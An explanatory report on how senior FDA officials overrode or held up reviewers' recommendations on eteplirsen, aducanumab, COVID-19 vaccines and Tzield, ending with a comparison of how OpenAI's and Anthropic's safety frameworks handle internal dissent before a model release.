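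A trial of eteplirsen at higher doses would test the dispute most directly. According to DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*, one such trial reached its primary completion date on 7 September 2026, almost ten years after the approval. The primary completion date is when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

Unger had also predicted that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed a benefit. In mid-2026 it was still on sale under accelerated approval. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported $230.6 million in second-quarter revenue from its three exon-skipping drugs. The FDA is considering full approval for the other two, golodirsen and casimersen, and expects to decide by 28 February 2027, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS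 45* (2026). If the agency refuses, it could take those two drugs off the market.

### What outsiders can check

The FDA published Woodcock's and Unger's memos, Unger's appeal, the board's report, and the medical and statistical reviews. From these, an outsider can follow the dispute almost day by day and redo some of the calculations.

Woodcock's memo lists the results for each boy in the 12-boy trial. Among the nine who could still walk and had a final biopsy, the correlation between dystrophin and change in the movement score was about 0.8. Without the boy who had the most dystrophin, it falls to about 0.6, and for the six-minute walk it is about 0.5. So Unger went too far when he wrote that there was no correlation. But nine boys is a very small sample, and a boy with naturally milder disease might have both more dystrophin and a slower decline, even without the drug.

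The original file contains less about Jenkins, the most senior official who opposed Woodcock inside the drug centre. Unger cited Jenkins's support as a "verbal communication", and the board only summarised Jenkins's comments on Woodcock's draft. His highly critical memo to Califf came out later, as BioSpace's *FDA Docs Reveal CDER Chief Skirted Procedures Approving Sarepta’s Controversial Drug Eteplirsen* reported. If Unger had not appealed, the board would not have interviewed Woodcock, and her remarks about Sarepta's need for money might never have entered the record.

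## Aducanumab, 2021: approval against the committee and the statisticians

Eteplirsen barely raised dystrophin, but aducanumab had a much larger effect on its target. The drug, a monthly antibody infusion, clears plaque, the clumps of amyloid protein that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. FDA staff agreed that it removed plaque but disagreed about whether it slowed patients' decline.

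### Two identical trials with opposite results

Biogen ran two large trials of the same design, according to Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni's *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (2021). Trial 301 had 1,647 participants and trial 302 had 1,638. The participants had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, and amyloid visible on brain scans. They received a low dose of aducanumab, a high dose or a placebo. The main measure was an 18-point scale of how well people think, remember and manage daily life.

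An independent committee ran a futility analysis, which checks whether a trial still has a realistic chance of success, using data up to December 2018 from about half the participants. The analysis pooled the two trials and assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both. The chances looked poor, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

Researchers had kept collecting data in the meantime, and the fuller results differed sharply between the trials. In 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a small but statistically significant difference. In 301, the high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group. The low dose had similar, mildly favourable results in both trials.

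FDA approval normally requires two good trials, or one good trial and other evidence that confirms it. The clinical reviewers thought 302 could be the good trial if they could explain why 301 had failed. They looked for confirmation in trial 103, an earlier study of 197 people. In that trial, higher doses removed more plaque, and patients on the highest dose declined less. But Biogen had designed 103 mainly to test safety, and many patients dropped out.

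### Explaining the failed trial

The clinical reviewers' main explanation was the dose, according to meeting minutes in the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). Aducanumab can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, especially in carriers of the APOE ε4 gene variant. Biogen therefore started carriers on a lower dose, then changed the rules partway through to allow them the full dose. By then trial 301 was further along in enrollment than trial 302, so fewer of its carriers received a long run of full doses.

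On this view, 301 had tested a weaker treatment. The reviewers also pointed out that several patients whose disease was progressing unusually fast had ended up in 301's high-dose group by chance. When they compared patients who had received more than eight full doses in a row with similar placebo patients, the drug seemed to help about equally in both trials.

If dose was the explanation, patients who received more of the drug should have done better, but the statisticians showed that they often hadn't. After the rule change, the low dose did better than the high dose in trial 302. People without the gene variant had been eligible for the full dose from the start, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. Removing three of the four fastest-declining patients from trial 301 did not change its result, although the clinical reviewers replied that other ways of excluding such patients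 did.

These findings considerably weaken the dose explanation, but they are less convincing as evidence that the drug doesn't work. The statisticians were also comparing subgroups after the results were known, which they had criticized the clinical reviewers for doing. Anyone who divides up a failed trial in enough ways will probably find a group that did well, and such comparisons can lose the protection of random assignment.

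The FDA's pharmacologists calculated how likely chance was to produce favourable results across so many doses and measures, and found it extremely unlikely. The statisticians objected that the calculation gave weight to extra measures that nobody had planned to use that way. Adding measures could make chance look less likely even if the drug had almost no effect on them.

The two sides also disagreed about whether patients had guessed their treatment. A patient who develops brain swelling may realise they are on the real drug, which can affect how well they seem to do. The clinical reviewers answered that Study 302's results were similar in treated patients with and without this side effect.

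### What the committee was asked

On 6 November 2020 the advisory committee voted on four questions, and members could answer yes, no or "uncertain". The table summarises the wording in FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) and the votes Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 302, viewed without regard for 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
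| Does 103 provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the studies and analyses, is it reasonable to treat 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Several members objected to the first question because they had to answer it without considering a failed trial of identical design. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, called the day "terrifically one-sided" and complained that the FDA's statistician had not given his own presentation. Emerson seems to have been wrong about the presentation, because the FDA's internal review recorded that the statisticians had prepared one, and Oakes quoted their reviewer, Tristan Massie, calling for another study. But Emerson had reason to complain about the balance, because Billy Dunn, the head of the neuroscience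 office, had opened the meeting with a strong case for approval.

If the framing favoured the drug, the almost unanimous vote against it is more impressive. The framing may also have hardened members' opposition by annoying them, though nobody can tell by how much. *FDA adcom members argue against aducanumab in JAMA editorial* (Boggs, 2021) reports that three members were still arguing against the drug the following spring, in an editorial in the medical journal JAMA.

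### The turn to accelerated approval

For nine months after Biogen completed its application, the FDA considered aducanumab only for standard approval. On 31 March and 7 April 2021 the reviewers took the case to a council of senior officials that advises the drug centre on difficult decisions. Its members included the centre's director, Patrizia Cavazzoni, and Ellis Unger, whom Janet Woodcock had overruled on eteplirsen.

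The council agreed that Study 302 was positive and Study 301 was negative. Most members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for approval and recommended a third trial. One member argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take a drug that didn't help them and could harm their brains. Another thought Biogen had already met the standard.

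One senior leader suggested accelerated approval, but the council didn't discuss whether it suited aducanumab because nobody had presented it as an option.

Less than three weeks later, on 26 April, Dunn's office and the office for new drugs recommended accelerated approval to Cavazzoni. She agreed, as did the heads of the FDA's biologics centre and its cancer centre and the directors of clinical pharmacology and medical policy. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, dissented. Shahvree Buckman-Garner, whose office included both the statisticians and the pharmacologists, said she understood both sides, Fierce Biotech reported. The released files describe no internal discussion after that day. The FDA told Biogen about the accelerated approval route on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June.

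The FDA had listed accelerated approval as one of five options in June 2019, when it first discussed the stopped trials with Biogen. But Dunn told the advisory committee in November 2020 that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. The FDA had also advised in its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit. That guidance was still in force when the agency took the opposite view and approved aducanumab.

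### A question changed after the vote

After switching to accelerated approval, the FDA had to judge whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee that question. The closest question the committee had voted on was the third, about the biology of the disease, but a member could vote yes on it and still doubt that patients would benefit.

This let the FDA argue that it had followed its advisers. Dunn and colleagues wrote that, like the committee, they had concluded that the trial data alone did not convincingly show a benefit, and had then turned to a part of the law meant for uncertain cases. Alzforum reported that Lon Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Southern California, called the change "face-saving" by an agency that had argued too strongly for the drug.

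The FDA's new argument was a problem because it depended on a claim about plaque that neither the committee nor the council had considered. Changing the basis for a decision after hearing advice is not wrong in itself, since consulting experts would be pointless if the agency could never respond. The House investigators accepted that the FDA had no duty to ask the committee or the council about the claim, but called its failure to do so a "particularly notable lapse", given what Dunn had said in November.

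Dunn (2021) explained the change in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, dated the day of the approval. A second committee meeting might have delayed the decision a little, but the FDA would have learned whether its advisers believed the new argument.

The agency also had new evidence to show the advisers. It told the House investigators that it had relied partly on data from two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which had not been available in November. Lecanemab's early results had been public since 2018, so the main addition was a donanemab trial announced in January 2021. New evidence is a good reason to consult the advisers again as well as to reconsider a drug.

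The council's current rules only partly deal with this problem. Under FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research Medical Policy and Program Review Council* (2026), any employee of the drug centre can propose a topic, so a statistician who objected to a change of approval route could ask the council to consider it. But the rules don't require anyone to return to the council when FDA changes the grounds for an approval, and the council can only make recommendations.

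### The FDA's defence and the critics' answer

Dunn and colleagues argued that aducanumab met the legal test, which requires a benefit to be "reasonably likely", not certain. Earlier antibodies had failed in trials, but they had removed less plaque or none. The newer ones removed more, and their makers had reported some benefit to patients. While they waited, people with Alzheimer's would also go on losing brain function that no later treatment could restore. Many patients had told the agency that they would accept some uncertainty to get a drug sooner.

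The risks seemed manageable to them. Scans showed brain swelling or bleeding in 41% of patients on aducanumab and 10% of those on placebo, but about three quarters of these cases caused no symptoms, and serious symptoms were rare.

Critics replied that this was a strange use of a surrogate endpoint. The FDA usually relies on one when measuring the real benefit would take years, but Biogen had already tried to measure that benefit in two large trials, and the results conflicted. Even Peter Stein, who ran the office for new drugs and supported the approval, accepted that it "veers" from the typical case, according to Fierce Biotech.

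Trial 301 also counted against relying on plaque, because the drug removed plaque in that trial too, but the high dose did not slow patients' decline on the main measure. The FDA's case rested partly on comparing average results across studies, and the statisticians thought this comparison depended heavily on trial 103, the smallest and weakest of the three. The surrogate had some evidence behind it in April 2021, but that evidence was much less settled than Cavazzoni suggested on approval day. In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, she wrote that aducanumab's trials were the first to show that reducing plaque "is expected to lead to" slower decline.

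### What the investigations found

The first investigation began before the approval. In December 2020 the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained to the FDA that it had worked too closely with Biogen. After a second letter, Cavazzoni asked the drug centre's medical policy office to investigate. The office finished its report on 30 May 2021, a week before the approval, but the public saw none of it until the House committees released selected pages in December 2022. The office's director had backed approval in April, so the review was not very independent, although it still criticised the agency.

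It found that the statisticians had gradually dropped out of the work. They helped with the first analyses in 2019 but had little part in the later ones, which tried to explain trial 301. Massie said the neurology division told them they were no longer needed. A clinical reviewer thought they might have been uncomfortable with that kind of analysis. The statisticians also recalled Dunn telling them that they didn't have to review 301 at all. But their director believed their job was to judge all the evidence.

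According to the review, the neuroscience office did not grasp how deep the disagreement was until about ten days before the committee's briefing papers were due. This is surprising, because the statisticians had been voicing reservations in meetings with Biogen for a year. Dunn remembered discussing the disagreement with the statisticians' leaders, but their director did not remember the meeting. The FDA had also promised to try to finish its review by December 2020, and reviewers on both sides said this made it hard to postpone the committee meeting. The agency took until June 2021, so spending a few weeks in October resolving the dispute might not have delayed the approval.

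The FDA wrote the briefing document jointly with Biogen, the drug's maker. It had done this with companies only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer staff said they would hesitate to do so when reviewers disagreed. The statisticians first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Their review went into an appendix that began on page 246.

The FDA also kept poor records of its contacts with Biogen. The House investigators counted 66 calls and substantive email exchanges with no official record beyond scheduling emails. Biogen wrote the minutes of many working meetings and sent them to the FDA, which did not always file them. The agency could not tell investigators how many contacts there had been. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether a regulator was too accommodating when the company keeps the best record of their meetings.

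The internal review defended the early contacts partly because Dunn had thought Study 302 might be "a home run". The House investigators answered that the FDA had agreed to collaborate in June 2019, before anyone had done the analyses needed to judge whether it was. They recommended better records and a protocol for joint briefing documents. The internal review had made similar recommendations, and in August 2022 the FDA was still carrying them out.

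### Resignations, a narrower label and withdrawal

Three committee members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, the Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The FDA defended its broad label to the House investigators by saying that there was no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in the early stages of the disease, and that patients who started early might otherwise fall outside the label as they got worse. This argument supports letting patients continue treatment but hardly justifies starting it in advanced disease. A month after the approval, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request to advise starting treatment only at the stages the trials had covered.

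Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Several major hospitals, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or pay for the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of its target patients. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) described the limits as effectively dooming the drug commercially. Aducanumab earned $3 million in 2021, equivalent to a year's treatment for about 50 patients at the original list price.

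In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments, including lecanemab, and that it had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

A year later, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department (HHS OIG) published a broader study of 24 accelerated approvals, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). It found worrying departures from normal practice in three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, it had also considered analyses that were not in the companies' original plans.

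The investigators had chosen ten of the 24 drugs after people they interviewed raised concerns about them, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens. The investigators also didn't judge whether the approvals were right. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) noted that the study found no malfeasance or systemic problems.

Congress had already passed a law in December 2022 letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The same law created a council on accelerated approvals. BioPharma Dive reported that the inspector general recommended the FDA specify when staff must consult this council, for example when reviewers can't agree or an advisory committee has serious concerns. Aducanumab would have met both conditions. The FDA rejected that recommendation but agreed to keep better records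 of its meetings with companies.

### Were the dissenters right?

The FDA first asked whether the trials justified standard approval, and the agency's leaders eventually agreed with the statisticians that they did not. The dissent, along with the committee's vote and the council's advice, seems to have changed the outcome, since Biogen got a conditional approval and had to run another trial.

Later trials of similar drugs give more support to the FDA's eventual reason for approving aducanumab, that removing amyloid plaque was reasonably likely to slow decline. Lecanemab and donanemab both remove a lot of plaque. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those on lecanemab declined by 0.45 points less over 18 months than those on placebo, on the same scale Biogen had used for aducanumab. In another large trial, donanemab slowed decline by about 0.7 points. The FDA gave standard approval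 to lecanemab in 2023 and to donanemab in 2024.

These results make it more plausible that removing plaque helps patients, as FDA leaders had predicted. They also make the result of Study 302 look less like a fluke, because its 0.39-point difference was close to lecanemab's. Collins may have been too sceptical when she argued that the evidence could not support even accelerated approval.

But the later trials don't show that the FDA had enough evidence in April 2021, because a prediction can come true even if the reasons for it were weak. Roche's gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed to slow decline in two trials in 2022. The benefits of lecanemab and donanemab are also small on an 18-point scale, and doctors still disagree about whether they justify the risk of brain swelling and bleeding.

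Nobody knows whether aducanumab itself works. The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial, but the lecanemab trial had results only 15 months after aducanumab's approval. If the agency had required a third trial before approval, as most of its council wanted, Biogen would have had a stronger reason to finish it, because it would have needed the result to sell the drug. Biogen might still have given up once lecanemab succeeded.

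## COVID-19 vaccines and Tzield, 2025 to 2026: overrides that restricted or delayed products

Senior FDA officials approved eteplirsen and aducanumab although many reviewers wanted to refuse them. In 2025 and 2026, reviewers wanted to approve several COVID-19 vaccines and Tzield, a diabetes drug, but officials who had arrived under the Trump administration narrowed the vaccine approvals and delayed Tzield seven weeks past its deadline.

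### Narrower labels for COVID-19 vaccines

Novavax applied for full approval of its COVID-19 vaccine, Nuvaxovid, for everyone aged 12 and over. On 1 April 2025, the decision deadline, FDA reviewers concluded that the vaccine met the legal standard for that whole group, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*. The same day, the interim head of the agency's biologics centre and other FDA leaders asked staff to pause the approval, according to an addendum to the FDA review.

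Vinay Prasad, a cancer researcher who had criticised boosters for healthy adults and children, took over the centre in May. Fortune (2025) reported that his predecessor, Peter Marks, had left under pressure after disagreements with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On 16 May, Prasad's *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2025) limited Nuvaxovid to people aged 65 and over and those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that puts them at high risk. The chair of the review team wrote that the changes followed requests from Prasad and from the commissioner's special assistant, Tracy Beth Høeg, CBS News reported. Høeg later held up Tzield.

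Two weeks later, Prasad's (2025) *Center Director Override Memo* set almost the same limits on Moderna's new vaccine, mNEXSPIKE, which the company had also wanted to sell to everyone aged 12 and over. In July, Prasad narrowed the approval of Moderna's older vaccine, Spikevax, for children aged six months to 11 years. Reviewers would have approved it for all children in that age group, but Prasad saw too little evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks for healthy children, according to BioSpace's *Vinay Prasad Overruled Reviewers on Moderna’s COVID-19 Shot for Kids*.

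### Prasad's reasons

In the Novavax memo, Prasad accepted that the large trials of 2020 and 2021 had shown that COVID-19 vaccines prevented symptomatic illness. But the virus had since changed, and most people had gained some immunity. The evidence for updated vaccines came from antibody levels and observational studies, which compare people who chose to get vaccinated with people who didn't. Prasad argued that nobody had established how much a rise in antibodies protects against severe disease. He also thought the observational studies could mislead, because people who seek out boosters tend to look after their health in other ways.

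He then argued that healthy people had little left to gain. The share of infections that end in death had fallen about tenfold, and he cited an estimate of fewer than 7 deaths per 100,000 infections for adults below 73 without other illnesses. Even rare harms, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, might then outweigh the benefit.

mNEXSPIKE raised a further problem. Moderna's main trial found that it worked about as well as Spikevax, but Prasad objected that nobody knew how well Spikevax itself was working by then. The largest trial had given mNEXSPIKE to 5,706 people, too few to rule out uncommon side effects. Both companies agreed to run a placebo-controlled trial in people aged 50 to 64 without risk factors, and good results could support a broader label.

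These reasons are specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, the reference lists show that Prasad and Høeg co-wrote several of the studies he relied on, including one about bias in observational studies. A careful reader would look for replies from other researchers, though the shared authorship doesn't make the studies wrong.

Prasad called the reviewers' work "commendable" and disagreed with "certain aspects" of their conclusions, but he didn't set out their case for a broader label or reply to it point by point. Peter Stein had done both with the statistician's argument about aducanumab. Prasad also didn't explain the April pause, which began before he joined the agency. By the time he wrote, the vaccine had been delayed for more than six weeks.

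Much of the dispute was about what evidence the FDA should demand. The agency had handled updated COVID-19 vaccines much like each year's new flu vaccines, without asking for a new trial of whether they prevented illness. Prasad wanted trials for people at low risk. Four days after the Novavax memo, he and the commissioner, Marty Makary, published a framework that applied the same limits to COVID-19 vaccines in general. A reviewer with a better analysis of Nuvaxovid's antibody data would therefore have been unlikely to change Prasad's mind.

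A spokesperson for the health department told CBS News that describing Prasad as overruling the agency's scientists was "a distortion of the facts". That seems inconsistent with the title of his Moderna memo. Such interventions were unusual but not new. Marks had approved boosters during the pandemic despite the doubts of two senior vaccine officials, who then left. One of them, Phil Krause, later criticised Makary and his aides too, so he did not consistently side with either approval or restriction.

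### The refusal to review Moderna's flu vaccine

In February 2026 Prasad signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's flu vaccine, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. David Kaslow, a senior career official in the vaccine office, had reportedly written a memo objecting to the refusal. The FDA reversed itself about a week later.

The quick reversal doesn't show that Kaslow's memo persuaded anyone, since Moderna and the press were also pressuring the agency. If the refusal had stood, the public might never have seen his objection, because the FDA's duty to publish its reviews applies only to products it approves.

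### Tzield and the priority voucher

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Tzield (teplizumab) is an antibody that slows this attack. The FDA approved it in 2022 to delay the disease in people with early signs but no obvious symptoms. Sanofi, which sells the drug, then applied for approval to treat patients who had recently reached stage 3, when the disease is fully established.

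The application relied on the PROTECT trial, which randomly assigned 328 children and adolescents to Tzield or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. Researchers measured C-peptide, a substance the body releases as it makes insulin. After 78 weeks, C-peptide was 59% better preserved in the treated group, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Teplizumab-mzwv for Children* (2026). C-peptide is a surrogate endpoint, as dystrophin was for eteplirsen.

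In October 2025 the FDA gave the application a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Makary had launched the pilot programme in June to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Under the programme, the review team presented its preliminary recommendation to a council of selected FDA officials, who then voted. Michael Davis, who succeeded Høeg as acting head of the drug centre, wrote in an FDA memo on the dispute that neither the company nor the reviewing division had asked for the voucher. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) pointed out that this contradicted Makary's statement that review staff nominated the drugs.

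| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | The council discusses Tzield and votes |
| 2 February 2026 | Part of the review team briefs Makary, Høeg and Prasad, without a vote |
| 1 and 8 April | The council votes twice more |
| 9 April | Høeg tells the reviewers and their managers that she can't approve the application |
| 21 April | The FDA tells the company it will miss that day's deadline so that it can hold an advisory committee meeting |
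| 15 May | Høeg loses her job |
| 12 June | Davis signs his memo, and the diabetes division approves the drug |

The original deadline was 21 January, but the company made a major addition to its application in November, which gave the FDA three more months. The review took almost 11 months in all, about as long as the reviews the programme was meant to replace.

### What the reviewers and Høeg disagreed about

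At each council meeting, the reviewers argued that PROTECT's effect on C-peptide was strong enough for accelerated approval. They thought that the serious illnesses in the trial were probably unrelated to Tzield and that, even if they were related, they did not outweigh the drug's benefits under a narrower label with stronger warnings. A trial to confirm the benefit was already under way.

Høeg objected every time, including in October, seven weeks before she took charge of the drug centre. According to Davis, she disagreed with the reviewers about the risks of cancer, diabetic ketoacidosis and the Epstein-Barr virus. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Most people carry the Epstein-Barr virus without trouble, but it can become active again when a drug weakens the immune system.

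The reviewers had examined each ketoacidosis case and concluded that the drug was unlikely to have caused them. The FDA's specialists partly shared Høeg's concern about the virus. They found it biologically plausible that Tzield could reactivate it and recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Høeg had asked the agency's safety office for its own review of the cancer cases. The office examined five and found that it could not implicate Tzield as a direct cause from the available information.

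Her request therefore produced useful work, even though its conclusion went against her. Some of the advice on the virus dated from early January, so she can't take sole credit for the warning.

The Tzield label in FDA's *Approval Package* (2026) also limits the new use to ages 8 to 17, although Sanofi had applied to treat patients aged eight and older. Sanofi must complete the confirmatory trial by June 2029.

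### What Davis found in the file

Davis listed eight reviews and consultations by date and wrote that they all supported approval. Høeg had put no written review in the administrative file. She had not recorded her analysis of the safety findings, or her response to the reviewers' proposed warnings and the specialists' advice. Davis wrote that his memo therefore contained "no discussion of a counter-perspective".

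The FDA's policy calls for written reasons in such cases, but Høeg never formally refused the approval. The diabetes division had the authority to sign it, and she stopped the division from doing so, which had much the same effect as a refusal while it lasted. An official in the division approved the drug within three hours of Davis signing his memo on 12 June.

Davis's account is also limited because he was explaining why he had reversed his predecessor, and he compressed months of her objections into a few sentences. He gave the dates of the council's votes but not the results, so readers can't tell whether Høeg was alone or most of the council agreed with her.

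He cancelled the advisory committee meeting on the grounds that it would take time and money and that none of the reviews had called for one. The reviewers' agreement is decent evidence that the scientific question was not especially close. But when a centre's director and its reviewers have disagreed for six months, an outside panel is a reasonable way to test both sides' arguments. The best argument against waiting was that newly diagnosed children keep losing the ability to make insulin, and the approved use covers only those diagnosed recently.

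### Høeg's own account

In *Grateful to have been part of meaningful work at the FDA*, about two weeks after losing her job, Høeg defended her decision to call the meeting. She wrote that it helped show the vouchers had not become a "rubber stamp", and that the centre had met every deadline in 2026 until then. She also repeated what she had often told staff, that nobody should have to sign off on a decision they aren't comfortable with.

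This is a good principle for a reviewer, but it doesn't quite fit the Tzield case, since the division could have approved the drug without her signature. Høeg also did not explain her safety concerns in the post or mention ketoacidosis, the virus or cancer in connection with Tzield. The only detailed list of her objections therefore comes from the man who overturned her decision.

The FDA had other safety questions about Tzield that winter. In January, Close Concerns' *FDA delays priority review of Sanofi’s Tzield (teplizumab) for stage 3 T1D* summarised a Reuters report that the agency was looking into a patient's death, a seizure and a case of blood clotting. A later FDA review of side-effect reports found no deaths directly associated with the drug, but the review covered only US patients under 18. Høeg may have had these cases in mind, but she has not said so.

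In *FDA official Tracy Høeg fired after refusing to resign*, Høeg described to Demasi in an interview "phone calls, text messages, pressure from above" over drug decisions. She suspected that she was fired because she was close to Makary, who had resigned a few days earlier. She did not link her removal to Tzield.

### Overrides with and without written reasons

A detailed explanation lets other people check a decision later, whether or not the decision was right. Prasad explained his position on vaccinating healthy 40-year-olds at length, and he could still be wrong. If the trials he asked for show a large benefit in healthy people aged 50 to 64, anyone can find the assumption that failed in his memos. Høeg did not explain her Tzield decision at length, though she could be right about it. If the Tzield trial reveals a serious harm in 2029, nobody will be able to tell from the file whether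 she had good evidence for it or had guessed.

Her successor, Davis, needed those reasons sooner. He wrote that it was important to consider her concerns before reversing her decision, but he had only other people's recollections of what she had said in meetings. A short memo would have stayed in the file after she left. She couldn't write one later because the FDA took her computers on the day she lost her job.

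Høeg had been objecting since October. If she had written two or three pages explaining her objections at any time in the next six months, the reviewers could have answered her before the deadline passed. Her best defence is that she had asked for a public meeting, where she would probably have had to explain herself, but that is a fair defence only for the weeks after 21 April.

### The voucher programme since Makary left

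Sanofi reportedly asked in May to take Tzield out of the voucher programme, and BioSpace could not establish what happened to the request. Davis described the council's votes as the practice "before May 2026", which suggests that the council no longer votes.

The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by the time Makary left that month. It has awarded none since, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The health department maintains that the pilot is still going, but Liu (2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved it, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. Drugs that already had vouchers could still benefit. Fidler (2026) reported that in July the FDA approved a Merck cholesterol pill that had one, in *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*.

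Liu also reported that the FDA appears to have stopped publishing its complete response letters, in which it tells companies why it won't approve a drug. The letters were among the few official sources on refusals, so overrides that block a product may become even harder for outsiders to find.

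## What AI companies' rules and the law say about dissent before a release

When Tracy Beth Høeg held up Tzield without writing down why, her successor could cite an FDA policy that called for written reasons. Staff at an AI company may have no such rule to cite. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks are fairly clear about who decides on a release and what evidence they should see, but offer little recourse to a reviewer who thinks the decision is wrong.

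The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them quickly. Anthropic (2026) listed four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. OpenAI's current rules date from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting them because they no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still used the framework in September to assess its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

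### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group judges whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If the automated tests don't settle the matter, the group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

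If a model has reached one of these levels, staff also write a report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes.

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which the framework expressly denies any power to "filibuster". This rule is sensible because the group could otherwise block a release by delaying its advice, a veto it was never given, and because an executive may need to withdraw a model before the group can meet. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies, for which the framework already has a fast-track review, and leaders don't have to explain why they decided without the group.

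The same leaders appoint the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who keeps opposing releases could lose the seat without anyone having to give a reason. The chair makes any necessary final decisions, and the framework doesn't require the chair to report minority views. An executive may therefore receive a single recommendation from a split group, much as an FDA decision-maker may hear one statistical position from a divided statistics office.

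OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. If the chief executive later goes against the group's advice, that advice will be on file. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they could find out about an override.

The rules on the chief executive's own reasons are weaker. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws. The framework adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, which must include foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. This is useful because it helps a later reader see what would count as evidence that the decision was wrong. The group's recommendations "inform" the justification, but the framework doesn't require the writer to answer them and has no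 procedure for dissent.

The board's safety committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. But the *Preparedness Framework* gives a dissenting reviewer no right to take a case to the board. It also doesn't specifically require anyone to tell the directors when the chief executive rejects the group's advice, so their power to reverse a decision depends on their finding out about the dispute.

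OpenAI's leaders must provide resources for the framework, but they can still reorganise the people who carry it out. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outside assessors may add some independence. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, discussions with employees and publication. Outside assessors have less to lose by disagreeing than employees do, though OpenAI still controls access to the models.

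### Anthropic's internal feedback

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives dissent a more definite route to the board. It centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic's experts draft a report and then ask colleagues for comprehensive criticism, especially of weak methods and gaps in the analysis. They usually ask trusted outsiders too.

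The draft and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or releasing models. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

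This resembles the NRC's non-concurrence procedure in that an evaluator who thinks a test was unsound can expect the criticism to reach the directors even if the chief executive disagrees with it. But unlike the NRC's signatories, Anthropic's directors usually receive the feedback after the decision, and nobody has to answer it. The policy also doesn't specify whether the directors get the original comments or a summary, or what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

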